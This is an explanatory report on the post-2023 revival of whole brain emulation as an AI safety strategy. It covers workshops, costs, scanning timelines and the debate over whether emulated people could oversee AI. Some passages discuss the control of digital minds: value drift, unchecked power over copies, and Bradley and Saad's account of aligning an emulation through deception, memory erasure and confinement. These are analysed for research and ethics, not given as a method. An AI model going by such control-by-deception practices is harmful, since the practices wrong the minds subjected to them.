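# Whole brain emulation as an AI safety strategy: the revival since 2023

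## What whole brain emulation is, and why it returned as a safety proposal in 2023

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software that behaves as the original did. Nobody has yet done this for a person, and according to the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit devoted to the subject, nobody has a validated working model even of an animal with a few hundred neurons (Carboncopies (2025)). For most of the idea's history, people discussed it mainly in neuroscience, philosophy and science fiction. Since 2023 some researchers and funders have also discussed it as a way to reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. They hope that emulated people, running fast and in many copies, could help keep such systems safe if the technology is ready in time.

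### Emulation, simulation and the two requirements

The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail.

They define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x(t), which a rule f updates using inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and a closely matching initial state. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

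Brains probably cannot meet that test exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, in which case tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps this definition and gives an example of a system that does not meet it. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would recover the memory, or report that there was none.

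Building an emulation requires both a scan of one brain and a functional model to run it. The scan provides the connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses joining them, ideally with details of the molecules at each synapse. The functional model describes how neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the scan and the model as largely separate problems.

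Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how it changes from one moment to the next could be enough, and that researchers might have both without learning how thought arises from them. This matters for safety because knowing how intelligence works might help someone build a dangerous AI.

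### The idea before 2023

Safety from AI was not among the original motives. The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where the organisers deliberately left ethics and social consequences for later meetings. The roadmap's introduction lists benefits to research, the economic effects of copyable brains, "digital immortality" and tests of philosophical ideas.

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made the safety case for emulation in a 2011 talk, which Salamon delivered. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said that emulations are a relatively known quantity because they share human values. She did not expect a world of emulations to last, since emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones, but she thought that passing through such a world probably improves the odds of a good outcome.

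One of her reasons was that emulation could give the leader in an AI arms race more time to work on safety. Suppose the leader is four years ahead, the lead she gives the United States in building the atomic bomb, and reaches emulation first. If its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. This would require plenty of spare hardware and a leader willing to use the time on safety. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, because it needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also speeds up brain-inspired AI. She concluded that accelerating emulation was at least worth investigating.

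Carboncopies returned to the subject at an online workshop on 16 March 2019. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that the foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, asked whether emulation would let people keep pace with AI or would make matters worse, for instance by giving a single bad actor enormous power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, doubted that emulated people could keep up, and compared them to horses competing with cars. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, thought emulation was a terrible way to build a self-improving AI. Koene and Sandberg concluded that the danger of emulation research helping AI developers might be small, because copying low-level processes need not reveal the brain's algorithms. The speakers reached no common view, and were under no pressure to, because most forecasters still thought AGI was distant.

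### Shorter forecasts and the argument of 2023

Forecasts for AGI then shortened quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, cites two large surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five. The dates themselves deserve little trust, because the researchers who answered 2047 gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing. The shift towards earlier dates is much better supported, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way.

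In its workshop report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that backs ambitious early-stage technology, gives this shift as the reason to reopen the question. Earlier discussions had assumed that emulation was a long way off and that AGI might come at almost any time. Once AGI looked close, AI would come first by default, and only a deliberate effort could change that order.

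The reasoning is a case of differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive first. Emulations count as protective here because, in Foresight Institute's words, they would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". ("Aligned" means that a system's aims match what people want.) The presence of aligned software minds might then lessen the risk from unaligned ones. The organisers made the strategy depend on three conditions:

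- AGI is not extremely near.
- A concerted effort can speed up emulation a great deal.
- The speed-up brings no other serious risks or ethical problems.

The closer AGI is, the more valuable an early emulation would be, but the less time remains to build one. Some people at the meeting already expected AGI to arrive almost too soon for the plan to work. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI arrives from ten years to five.

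### Oxfordshire, May 2023

Allison Duettmann, who runs Foresight, and Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, chaired the workshop on 22 and 23 May 2023 and invited about thirty researchers. Some came from the small field of emulation and brain preservation, among them Koene, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation and Robert McIntyre of Nectome. Others, such as Mitya Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation and Todd Huffman of E11 Bio, worked on neuroscience or brain mapping. Thiergart, Jan Kirchner of OpenAI and Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety came from AI and AI safety. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book on a society of emulations, also spoke.

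After short talks, some of which presented plans for very fast scanning, the participants formed groups, drafted projects and voted on them. The top three projects won development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

First place went to a proposal to survey methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in three dimensions. The survey would compare the methods' resolution, speed and cost so that funders could choose which to develop. The winning group planned to spend its grant on another workshop to write the survey.

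In the second project, members proposed an experiment. They would find the simplest suitable set of neurons, whether an artificial network, a slice of tissue or a very small animal, then upload it and check that the copy had kept a memory. They would measure the errors, fix what they could and move up to a more complex system. The grant paid for a full specification of the experiment, which would cost between $550,000 and about $1 million to run.

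Third place went to a plan to explore brain-computer interfaces, devices that read from or write to a living brain, as aids to alignment. Since nobody knew which uses would work, the group planned to try many in parallel, then put more effort into those that looked promising or remained poorly tested, a rule borrowed from the mathematics of gambling machines with unknown payouts. Its grant went towards a map of current and expected devices and their likely effect on AI risk.

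The boldest proposal was "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", at an estimated cost of $10 million. The team would record extensive video and audio of a mouse's life, then use machine learning to infer an artificial neural network that could have produced the behaviour, constrained by what is known of the brain's architecture and wiring. Finally, they would scan the mouse's connectome and compare the virtual twin with the living animal on tasks new to both. This approach would not require solving neuroscience first. But, as in the diary example, recordings of behaviour may fit many different brains. By the 2008 definition, a model inferred from behaviour alone is a simulation, and making it anything more would depend largely on the scan.

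Participants were divided on AI safety. They thought that progress towards emulation could improve human oversight of AI and the feedback AI systems learn from, and that emulated people might be easier to align than AGI. They also feared that a better understanding of human cognition would speed up AI itself. Foresight Institute calls the discussion "exploratory and speculative" and does not say whether the three conditions hold. It does record a broad consensus that the 2008 roadmap needed an update.

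### Berkeley in 2024, San Francisco in 2025

Sixty people attended the second workshop, held in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024. The organisers broadened the topic to neurotechnology in general, including brain-computer interfaces as well as emulation. In *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Rao (2024) sorts the proposals into four pathways and includes rough estimates from the working groups.

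| Pathway | Idea | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | Map a human brain and model it from its biology | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation | Learn a model from recordings of behaviour and neural activity | $20 million or more for a mouse, $1–2 billion for a human | 4 years for a mouse, 7 for a human |
| Human enhancement | Use interfaces or gene editing to make people better at solving alignment | Over $1 billion for interfaces | More than 5 years for interfaces |
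| Prosocial AI | Build traits such as empathy into AI, using findings from neuroscience | $1 million | 3 years |

These figures are guesses, as Rao warns, and they sometimes conflict. For example, when the low-fidelity group presented its own project, it estimated that a comprehensive human model would take 20 years.

The participants' conclusions about safety were bolder than those of the year before. They concluded that high-fidelity emulation would solve alignment outright, because a good enough copy of a human is as aligned with humans as the original, but that it might arrive after AGI. Low-fidelity models might come sooner, but they would need large collections of brain and behaviour data that someone could abuse, and it would be harder to tell whether the models could suffer. Smarter humans might solve alignment, or might build unsafe AGI faster. One speaker, Maria Avramidou of Oxford,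 argued that an emulation may begin with human values, but that competition and the ability to copy itself could change them.

Funding then grew beyond the $6,000 of 2023. Foresight had started a grants programme that covered neurotechnology for AI safety, and at Berkeley it announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain. The next year, Foresight Institute's *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) put its grants in this area at $5 million a year.

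The third workshop met in San Francisco on 11 and 12 October 2025, again with about 60 participants. Several came from companies that make brain implants, including Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics. The stated purpose had also changed. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) puts medical uses first, and its case for AI safety is that neurotechnology might help people to "collaborate or compete" with AI systems or to build more human-like ones. The description no longer includes the earlier argument that emulations would themselves be the aligned software. Foresight released recordings of some talks but no written conclusions on safety like those of 2023 and 2024. There seems to have been no successor in 2026. At the end of July, Foresight Institute's *Workshops* listed no past or upcoming event on emulation or neurotechnology for that year.

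### The unfinished roadmap

Foresight had hoped to publish the new roadmap at the 2024 workshop, but a working group in Berkeley that included Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart was still planning it. The group thought a few months would be enough. The plan included criteria for a successful emulation, timelines and an appendix on uses for AGI safety. The 2025 programme had a talk on "Implementing the WBE Roadmap" (Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* (2025)), but in June 2026 an update group hosted by Carboncopies was still working to publish the roadmap.

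The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a separate project, has filled part of the gap. Maximilian Schons, who recalls first hearing serious talk in 2023 of running a brain in software (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*), began it with Isaak Freeman in November 2024. Its project page lists Foresight among the funders and quotes Sandberg, who calls the report the most useful quantitative update on the roadmap he has seen. Three of its five authors had been in the Berkeley working groups. The report reviews recording, mapping and modelling in five species, and finds large advances in all three areas but no faithful emulation of any of the species. It leaves out ethical and social questions and mentions alignment only as one motive among several (Zanichelli and colleagues). The detailed case for emulation as a safety strategy, which the workshops had planned for the new roadmap,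 therefore remained unpublished.

### Supporters and critics

Some people, including Duettmann, want to accelerate emulation because they think a concerted push might produce human-like software minds soon enough to lower the risk from AGI. Others value brain maps for alignment. According to Rao, Andrew Payne of E11 Bio argued in Berkeley that the circuits behind human social instincts could guide the design of safer AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* represents a more sceptical camp, which expects AGI to arrive well before anyone can emulate a person. Others think the research is harmful because they fear it would hasten dangerous AI or add a second dangerous transition to the one AI brings. Because of these objections, *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, doubts that acceleration would be good overall.

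## Would emulated people make AI safer?

Anyone building an AI from scratch has to give it human values by writing them down, training it on examples or letting it learn from what people do. Each method can fail in ways that nobody notices until the system is powerful. A faithful copy of a person avoids this step because it already has that person's values. Supporters argue that if the original was trustworthy, the copy should be too.

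The 2025 essay *A world of competing human emulations* presents a faster copy of a person as an existence proof that a weaker agent can have a stronger one on its side. It expects the copy to go on caring about the same family, the same friends and the survival of the world, and to have no wish to harm the original. Its author has yet to see a convincing plan for getting a stronger agent's support any other way. The essay is confident only that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, but it treats near-perfect loyalty as possible for some people.

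Even some opponents of the research accept much of this. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares emulation with AGI loosely modelled on the brain and with AGI built from scratch, and favours reaching emulation before AGI built from scratch. The dispute is mostly about what emulated people would do, and whether living people or ordinary AI could do it better. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives the most detailed objections, and also considers whether emulation would help if it came in time.

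### Copies of trusted people at work

The most common proposal is to copy a few trusted people and have the copies do alignment research or check what AI systems do. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion of a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, opens with the idea of running alignment researchers faster. OpenAI was then trying to build an automated alignment researcher, and a copied human might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model. One participant added that people roughly understand human minds, or can at least recognise the signs that one has gone badly wrong.

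Two commenters disagreed about whether faster researchers would be enough to solve alignment. One guessed that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone at the end. The other thought a century would be enough if alignment can be solved at all. Neither had evidence, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence.

A more concrete problem is that early copies might be unable to learn. Dalrymple said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably lack plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. The commenters imagined copying a gold medallist just before the International Mathematical Olympiad. The copy might pass the exam using what it already knew, but the student had done most of the figuring out during months of practice, and original research consists largely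 of that kind of work. Copies without plasticity would help only if someone could split big problems into pieces small enough to solve without forming new memories. Dalrymple was unsure whether that is possible. He doubted that uploading would save the world even with plasticity, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

Copies that can learn might still learn wrongly. The memo points out that small chemical changes have large effects on people. Antidepressants alter how they process emotion, benzodiazepines impair their ability to form memories, and a change to one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore be coherent but drift away from the original, as someone might after years on a drug. At worst, it could enter states that no biological brain can reach. According to the memo, a first copy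 could easily be, in effect, drunk or insane.

The drug comparison gives more reason to expect changes in mood and memory than a collapse of values, since millions of people take antidepressants without losing their basic decency. But an emulation with altered judgement would still be a poor overseer, and nobody could compare it with the living original, because current scanning methods destroy the brain.

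The memo also gives reasons to doubt that a copied human would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside language models, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing them. The argument about testing is stronger, because developers can put an AI through far more trials than they could decently inflict on a person. The argument about visibility is less secure because, as Bradley and Saad (2025) note in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, researchers disagree about how tractable it is to interpret highly capable models and how much doing so would help safety.

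### What one emulation would cost to run

The memo's estimates suggest that a digital person would cost more to consult than a biological one, though some supporters have assumed it would be much cheaper. They start from a fairly detailed model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, in which a computer updates each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. This takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the arithmetic alone.

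Most of that arithmetic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so at nearly every update there is no new signal to process. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50. Lower numerical precision would halve the remaining work, but adding long-term plasticity would roughly double it, leaving between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second.

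Memory then becomes the limit. An idle synapse needs almost no computation, but the machine must still store its strength, its connections and traces of its recent activity. The memo puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. It concludes that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central figure of 20,000. That central figure looks low, because dividing 3 to 5 petabytes by 80 gigabytes gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips. It seems to assume that the data can shrink by half or more. Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed.

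At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

Speed is also limited, because the program advances in steps of 0.1 simulated milliseconds and every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. At N times human speed, each step can take at most 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, a step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times, it can take only 10, which is too short even for the computation. Adding chips would reduce the work each one does but raise the cost, and at a hundred times human speed, sending a single message across the network would use up the whole step.

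An hour of emulated thought would cost $40,000 at ordinary human speed, or about $8,000 if the emulation ran at its maximum of about five times that speed. That is 40 to 200 times the memo's figure of $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker. The 20,000 chips running the emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model.

These numbers badly weaken Salamon's argument about an arms race, because at five times human speed a four-year lead gives twenty years of working time rather than four thousand. Even a fivefold speed-up is far beyond anything yet achieved. According to the memo, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran about 120 times slower than a brain. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan estimated much more crudely that one upload would need 1.2 million of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

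Emulations might come to need less computing power. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match what the brain does, several hundred times less than the detailed model needs. Distillation could bring emulations closer to that figure by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. But the smaller network would be only a simulation, so some of the reason for trusting a copy would no longer apply. The memo suggests that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that it could capture how their beliefs develop over months.

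Supporters can reply that price matters little when a task specifically requires a human mind. A few copies of a trusted person, at $40,000 an hour each, would be worth the money if they prevented a catastrophe. The memo's author agrees that any good case must rest on something specifically human, such as a particular person's identity, values or way of reflecting. But supporters then have to name a task that needs a human and that a living human with AI tools could not do. There are rather few such tasks if emulations run only five times as fast as living people.

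### Taking AGI's place in the economy

Some supporters hope that emulated workers would make AGI less tempting to build. If copies of skilled people could supply cheap and plentiful digital labour, companies would gain less from AGI, and governments would find a ban on it easier to maintain. Emulated people would also have a reason to want strict policing of large computers, since a criminal could use one to imprison them.

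Cost matters most here. In *The Economic Parity Challenge*, a talk at the first Foresight workshop, Cannell (2023) argued that emulation is economically viable only if it costs no more in total than AGI. He included the cost of scanning and imaging a brain as well as running the emulation, and compared the cost of imaging with that of training an AGI. He allowed that expensive uploads might be worth paying for up front if they helped ensure that AGI behaved as intended. This supports making a few special emulations, but not replacing AGI with emulations as a source of labour.

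Under a ban on AGI, emulations would compete with living workers instead of legal AGI, and on the memo's figures they would lose by a factor of at least 40. There would also be very few of them. The memo uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, which could run 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else. At five times human speed, those emulations would have the thinking time of 25,000 people working without a break. That workforce would be too small to replace AGI, and the chips would remain just as useful to anyone who wanted to break the ban.

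Robin Hanson's account of an emulation economy avoids this problem by assuming that emulations are cheap. In Foresight Institute's summary of his talk at the 2023 workshop, most emulations are copies of the most productive people and work long hours for subsistence wages. Costs might fall that far one day. But cheap emulations would speed up economic growth, which could put more money into AI research even if AI's share of the economy fell. Employers would still have reason to want AI systems, because they need no rest and developers can design them for a particular job.

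### Enhancing a copy step by step

A more ambitious plan starts with an emulated person and makes them smarter until they are a superintelligence with human values. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative online proposal, suggests a cautious way to do this. At first the copies work as ordinary researchers without changing themselves. Later they make one volunteer slightly smarter while the others watch her. Before anyone goes further, she describes the world she would like to see, perhaps while connected to a reliable lie detector.

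The author admits that the path is long and might still end in a superintelligence that doesn't care about people. The author claims only that the odds of avoiding this are better than with an AI trained heavily on puzzles and programming, because that training rewards behaviour and leaves the system's goals largely to chance.

The memo questions whether a human is the better starting point. Even a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, and making them much smarter is a far larger intervention. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose architecture engineers control. Meanwhile, everyone else would have to stop improving AI systems that were already more capable and easier to upgrade, which the memo calls unlikely without a worldwide moratorium.

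Competition could defeat the plan even among emulations. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* imagined one company that uses only faithful copies and a rival that rebuilds minds from the ground up, for instance by giving them a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The rival seems likely to win. The author replied that regulators could outlaw reckless changes, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves with little damage to their values. Both replies depend on rules and discoveries that do not yet exist. The gradual approach is most useful when nobody is racing, which is also when people have more time to try other approaches to alignment.

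### An emulation as a sample of human values

An AI might instead study an emulation to find out what people value. This needs fewer copies and less speed, so the running costs matter less. But if people's values vary widely, an emulation of one person would be a poor sample, and a bigger sample would require more people to give up their brains.

According to the memo, cheaper sources of evidence will probably provide most of what emulations could teach about human values. Language models have already learned a great deal about those values from human writing. Researchers can also interview living people and run experiments on them without killing them. If neuroscience can teach anything useful about how the brain forms values, it will probably do so long before a complete emulation exists.

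*A world of competing human emulations* suggests that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so that running the mind is the only exact way to find out what they would want, and surveys and language models give only a rough approximation. An AI that learns what its owner wants by watching the owner's choices would need an ever better model of the owner to serve them well in situations new to both, until it contained something close to an emulation. On this view, successful alignment is a slower way of arriving at emulation.

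A commenter objected that this rests on a disputed theory of ethics. If there are facts about how to turn a person's muddled feelings into consistent preferences, an AI might discover them without emulating anyone, while an emulated human might never find them. The author replied that the plan needs only some of the emulations to work out what they want, and that they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger had passed. This reply may rescue the plan, but it does not show that an AI needs an emulation to learn about human values. An AI that just has to avoid disaster may need only a sketch of those values.

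### Drift, selection and power

Even a perfect copy of a person would not stay identical to the original. *A world of competing human emulations* concedes that an emulation would tend to drift from its original over time, and would have to keep studying the original to stay loyal. A destructive scan would leave no original to study. One commenter remarked that people's values change over ten years anyway, and that a faster copy would change sooner. The author answered that people usually endorse such changes, but the commenter pointed out that their values have already changed by the time they endorse them.

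The low speeds in the memo help a little here. At five times human speed, ten years of change take two calendar years, which gives others some chance to notice, whereas at a thousand times human speed they take less than four days.

Choosing whom to copy is difficult too. A volunteer must accept certain physical death in exchange for an uncertain revival, possibly with a damaged mind. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* thought such people would be unusual and perhaps dangerous fanatics, and that only a few of them could contribute to alignment research. Others pointed to astronauts and mountaineers, or to people about to die anyway, who might well include a capable and sane researcher. Good candidates therefore probably exist, but the replies don't explain how to identify them. The choice matters more than it would for an ordinary job because every copy of a person shares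 that person's flaws.

A faithful copy of a decent person has that person's values, not "human values" in general. *3. Uploading* argues that uploads are not aligned with humans or with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. The 2025 essay's author agrees, and claims only that a copy is aligned with its original. The author proposes copying at least ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the majority can restrain the bad ones, as it does now.

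That remedy assumes that no one emulation, or owner of emulations, gets too far ahead. A critic of the essay argued that uploading allows bigger differences in power than have ever existed, and that governments protect people's rights partly because the people could overthrow them. Emulations on a private server could not overthrow its owner. The essay's author expects people to plan for this as the technology gets closer, and regards a few malicious humans as a much smaller danger than an unaligned AI. That defense is plausible if the alternative is unaligned AI, but emulations look considerably less safe than living overseers, who have limited power and can't copy themselves.

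### What people would owe to emulations

The same qualities that make an emulation trustworthy also give it a strong claim to decent treatment. In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Strategy*, Long (2023) called emulations an "easy case" in the debate over which AI systems deserve moral consideration. Most AI systems differ so much from people that nobody knows whether they can suffer. Long thinks a working copy of a human brain is similar enough to a human to count as conscious and as having interests.

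Bradley and Saad ask what it would take to align such a being. They imagine a company that creates an emulation named Emma. It tests her in fake worlds, makes her believe she has escaped, erases her memory when she chooses badly and deletes many versions of her along the way. They argue that this treatment is likely to wrong her in ten ways:

- creating her for use
- destroying her copies
- making her suffer
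- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- spying on her
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her a say in the rules she lives under

They also consider several defences. The company might give Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm, but kindness to one copy does not compensate another that the company has deleted. It might keep backups instead of deleting copies, but that only creates more minds to look after. It might argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned that way, they would create the race they feared. It might shape Emma to consent, but much of that shaping would happen before she could agree to it.

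Emma differs from the emulation that safety researchers have in mind. The company averages her from thousands of brain scans, and she goes through millions of subjective years of confusion before she can think clearly. A faithful copy of one volunteer would begin as a coherent adult who had agreed to the project before the scan. If the copy were reliably good, it would also need much less correction. But doubts about its fidelity are a reason to test it, and the most informative tests involve deception and surveillance, to which nobody can give fully informed consent. Mistreating a copy could be dangerous as well as wrong. The 2025 essay is otherwise confident in copies, but it suggests that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original.

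Bradley and Saad recommend delaying such systems until someone has resolved these problems, though they do not claim that aligning an emulation ethically is impossible. This delay is hard to combine with a rush to finish an emulation before AGI.

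## Could emulation arrive before advanced AI?

Three speakers at the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop described fast ways to scan a whole human brain, but more than three years later, nobody has mapped even a mouse brain.

### The fast proposals of 2023

Robert McIntyre had the shortest timetable; according to Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, he discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse would take no more than a year and cost under $100 million, and that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, could then learn the brain's structure much as they had learned language. He wanted researchers to practise on simpler brains first, using a pipeline in which a learning algorithm could correct every step by working back from errors in the result.

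His five years end in May 2028, and the scan now looks far more expensive than he hoped. Schons thinks recent advances could, with five years of work, bring the cost of mapping a mouse brain down to about $100 million. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

David Dalrymple, planning for AGI in ten years, favoured expansion microscopy, which swells fixed tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Fluorescent antibodies would mark the receptors at each synapse, and many machines would image slices in parallel. Experiments on human brain slices and organoids (small, lab-grown pieces of brain-like tissue) would show how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour. AI would use those results to infer whatever the scan could not measure directly.

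He expected trouble in tracing axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses barcoding, a way of labelling each neuron so that software can recognise its scattered pieces, as something that might block the plan. Dalrymple has dropped the plan, but E11 Bio has made progress on barcoding by developing protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of colours under the microscope.

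Logan Collins of Washington University proposed combining expansion with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense beams. He estimated that one dedicated beamline could image a human brain in about a year. His example used fourfold expansion and voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 300 nanometres wide, so each voxel would cover about 75 nanometres of the original tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the resolution needed for synapses at roughly 15 nanometres. Imaging at that resolution would require 125 times as many voxels and, at the same rate, take more than a century. Collins acknowledged that tracing neurons might need smaller voxels and more time.

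X-ray imaging has since reached a resolution below 40 nanometres, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. By the memo's estimate, imaging a human brain at that speed would take millions of years. Collins later compared electron microscopes with expansion microscopes, and by 2025 he considered a human connectome further off than a mouse one.

### Too little data

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics chip can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. Researchers lack the data to set the model's parameters, such as how quickly each neuron recovers after firing.

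The best source of such data would be a recording of every neuron in a living brain. Optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion, 860,000 times as many. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only half of them for a few minutes. For large brains, researchers will therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

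They recommend starting with worms, flies and fish larvae. If researchers collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same animal, they can find out by experiment which details an emulation needs. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus has begun to do this with a zebrafish larva. The team recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons while the fish responded to tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope.

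Schons thinks a programme with around $100 million in funding could produce an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic and gives them wide error bars. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human could take 20 to 50 more, pushing it to the late 2060s at the earliest. For the human budget, he also assumes that equipment will get much cheaper. At today's prices, he expects the first human wiring map alone to cost about $100 billion.

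The early date is also for a less useful kind of emulation than safety researchers want. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not preserve anyone's personality or memories. A generic emulation might be valuable to neuroscience, but it would not let researchers choose a person of good character to emulate.

### Scanning a human brain

The memo gives the clearest estimate of how long a scan would take. LICONN, the most advanced form of expansion microscopy, images 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours, so one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. At that rate, scanning a whole human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years.

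A microscope design called ExA-SPIM records 56 times as many voxels a second, which would cut the total imaging time to about 16,000 microscope-years, or just under five days per cubic millimetre. Scanning the brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes, which at up to $250,000 each would cost up to about $4 billion. But ExA-SPIM does not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, so this estimate depends on engineers combining its speed with LICONN's sharper images.

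Electron microscopy has a longer record but looks more expensive at this scale. The memo states that 20 electron microscopes took about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years, but no such scan has taken place and the figure is a projection. It matches the microscope time needed to image 500 cubic millimetres at 200 million voxels a second, with voxels 10 nanometres wide. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, treats a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Schons, the report estimates that imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years.

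| Scan | Microscope-years | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, electron microscopy | 80–100 | Projection |
| Human, electron microscopy | About 190,000 | Scaled up from the mouse projection |
| Human, expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 900,000 | Scaled up from a tiny sample |
| Human, expansion microscopy with faster optics | About 16,000 | Needs a combination nobody has built |

In reconstruction, the step after imaging, software traces each neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes. E11 Bio (2024) attributes more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to this proofreading, and Wellcome estimated that proofreading one might take 100,000 person-years. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool released in 2025, reduces the work by a factor of about 80. If that reduction held across a whole mouse brain, 1,250 person-years would remain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons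 and would still need 1.5 million person-years. Proofreading therefore has to become almost fully automatic for human brains to be reconstructed, and many experts expect that level of automation soon.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Scientists published the first connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of the worm. Schons blames this partly on the difficulty of recording an animal that twists and swings its head as it crawls. But the worm also shows how little researchers can learn from a map of connections alone.

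An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but not its receptors, which help determine what a signal does to the next neuron. Expansion microscopy can label four to six kinds of protein at a time, and up to 20 with repeated staining. Schons thinks an emulation might need hundreds labeled, which could make a single scan many times longer and more expensive.

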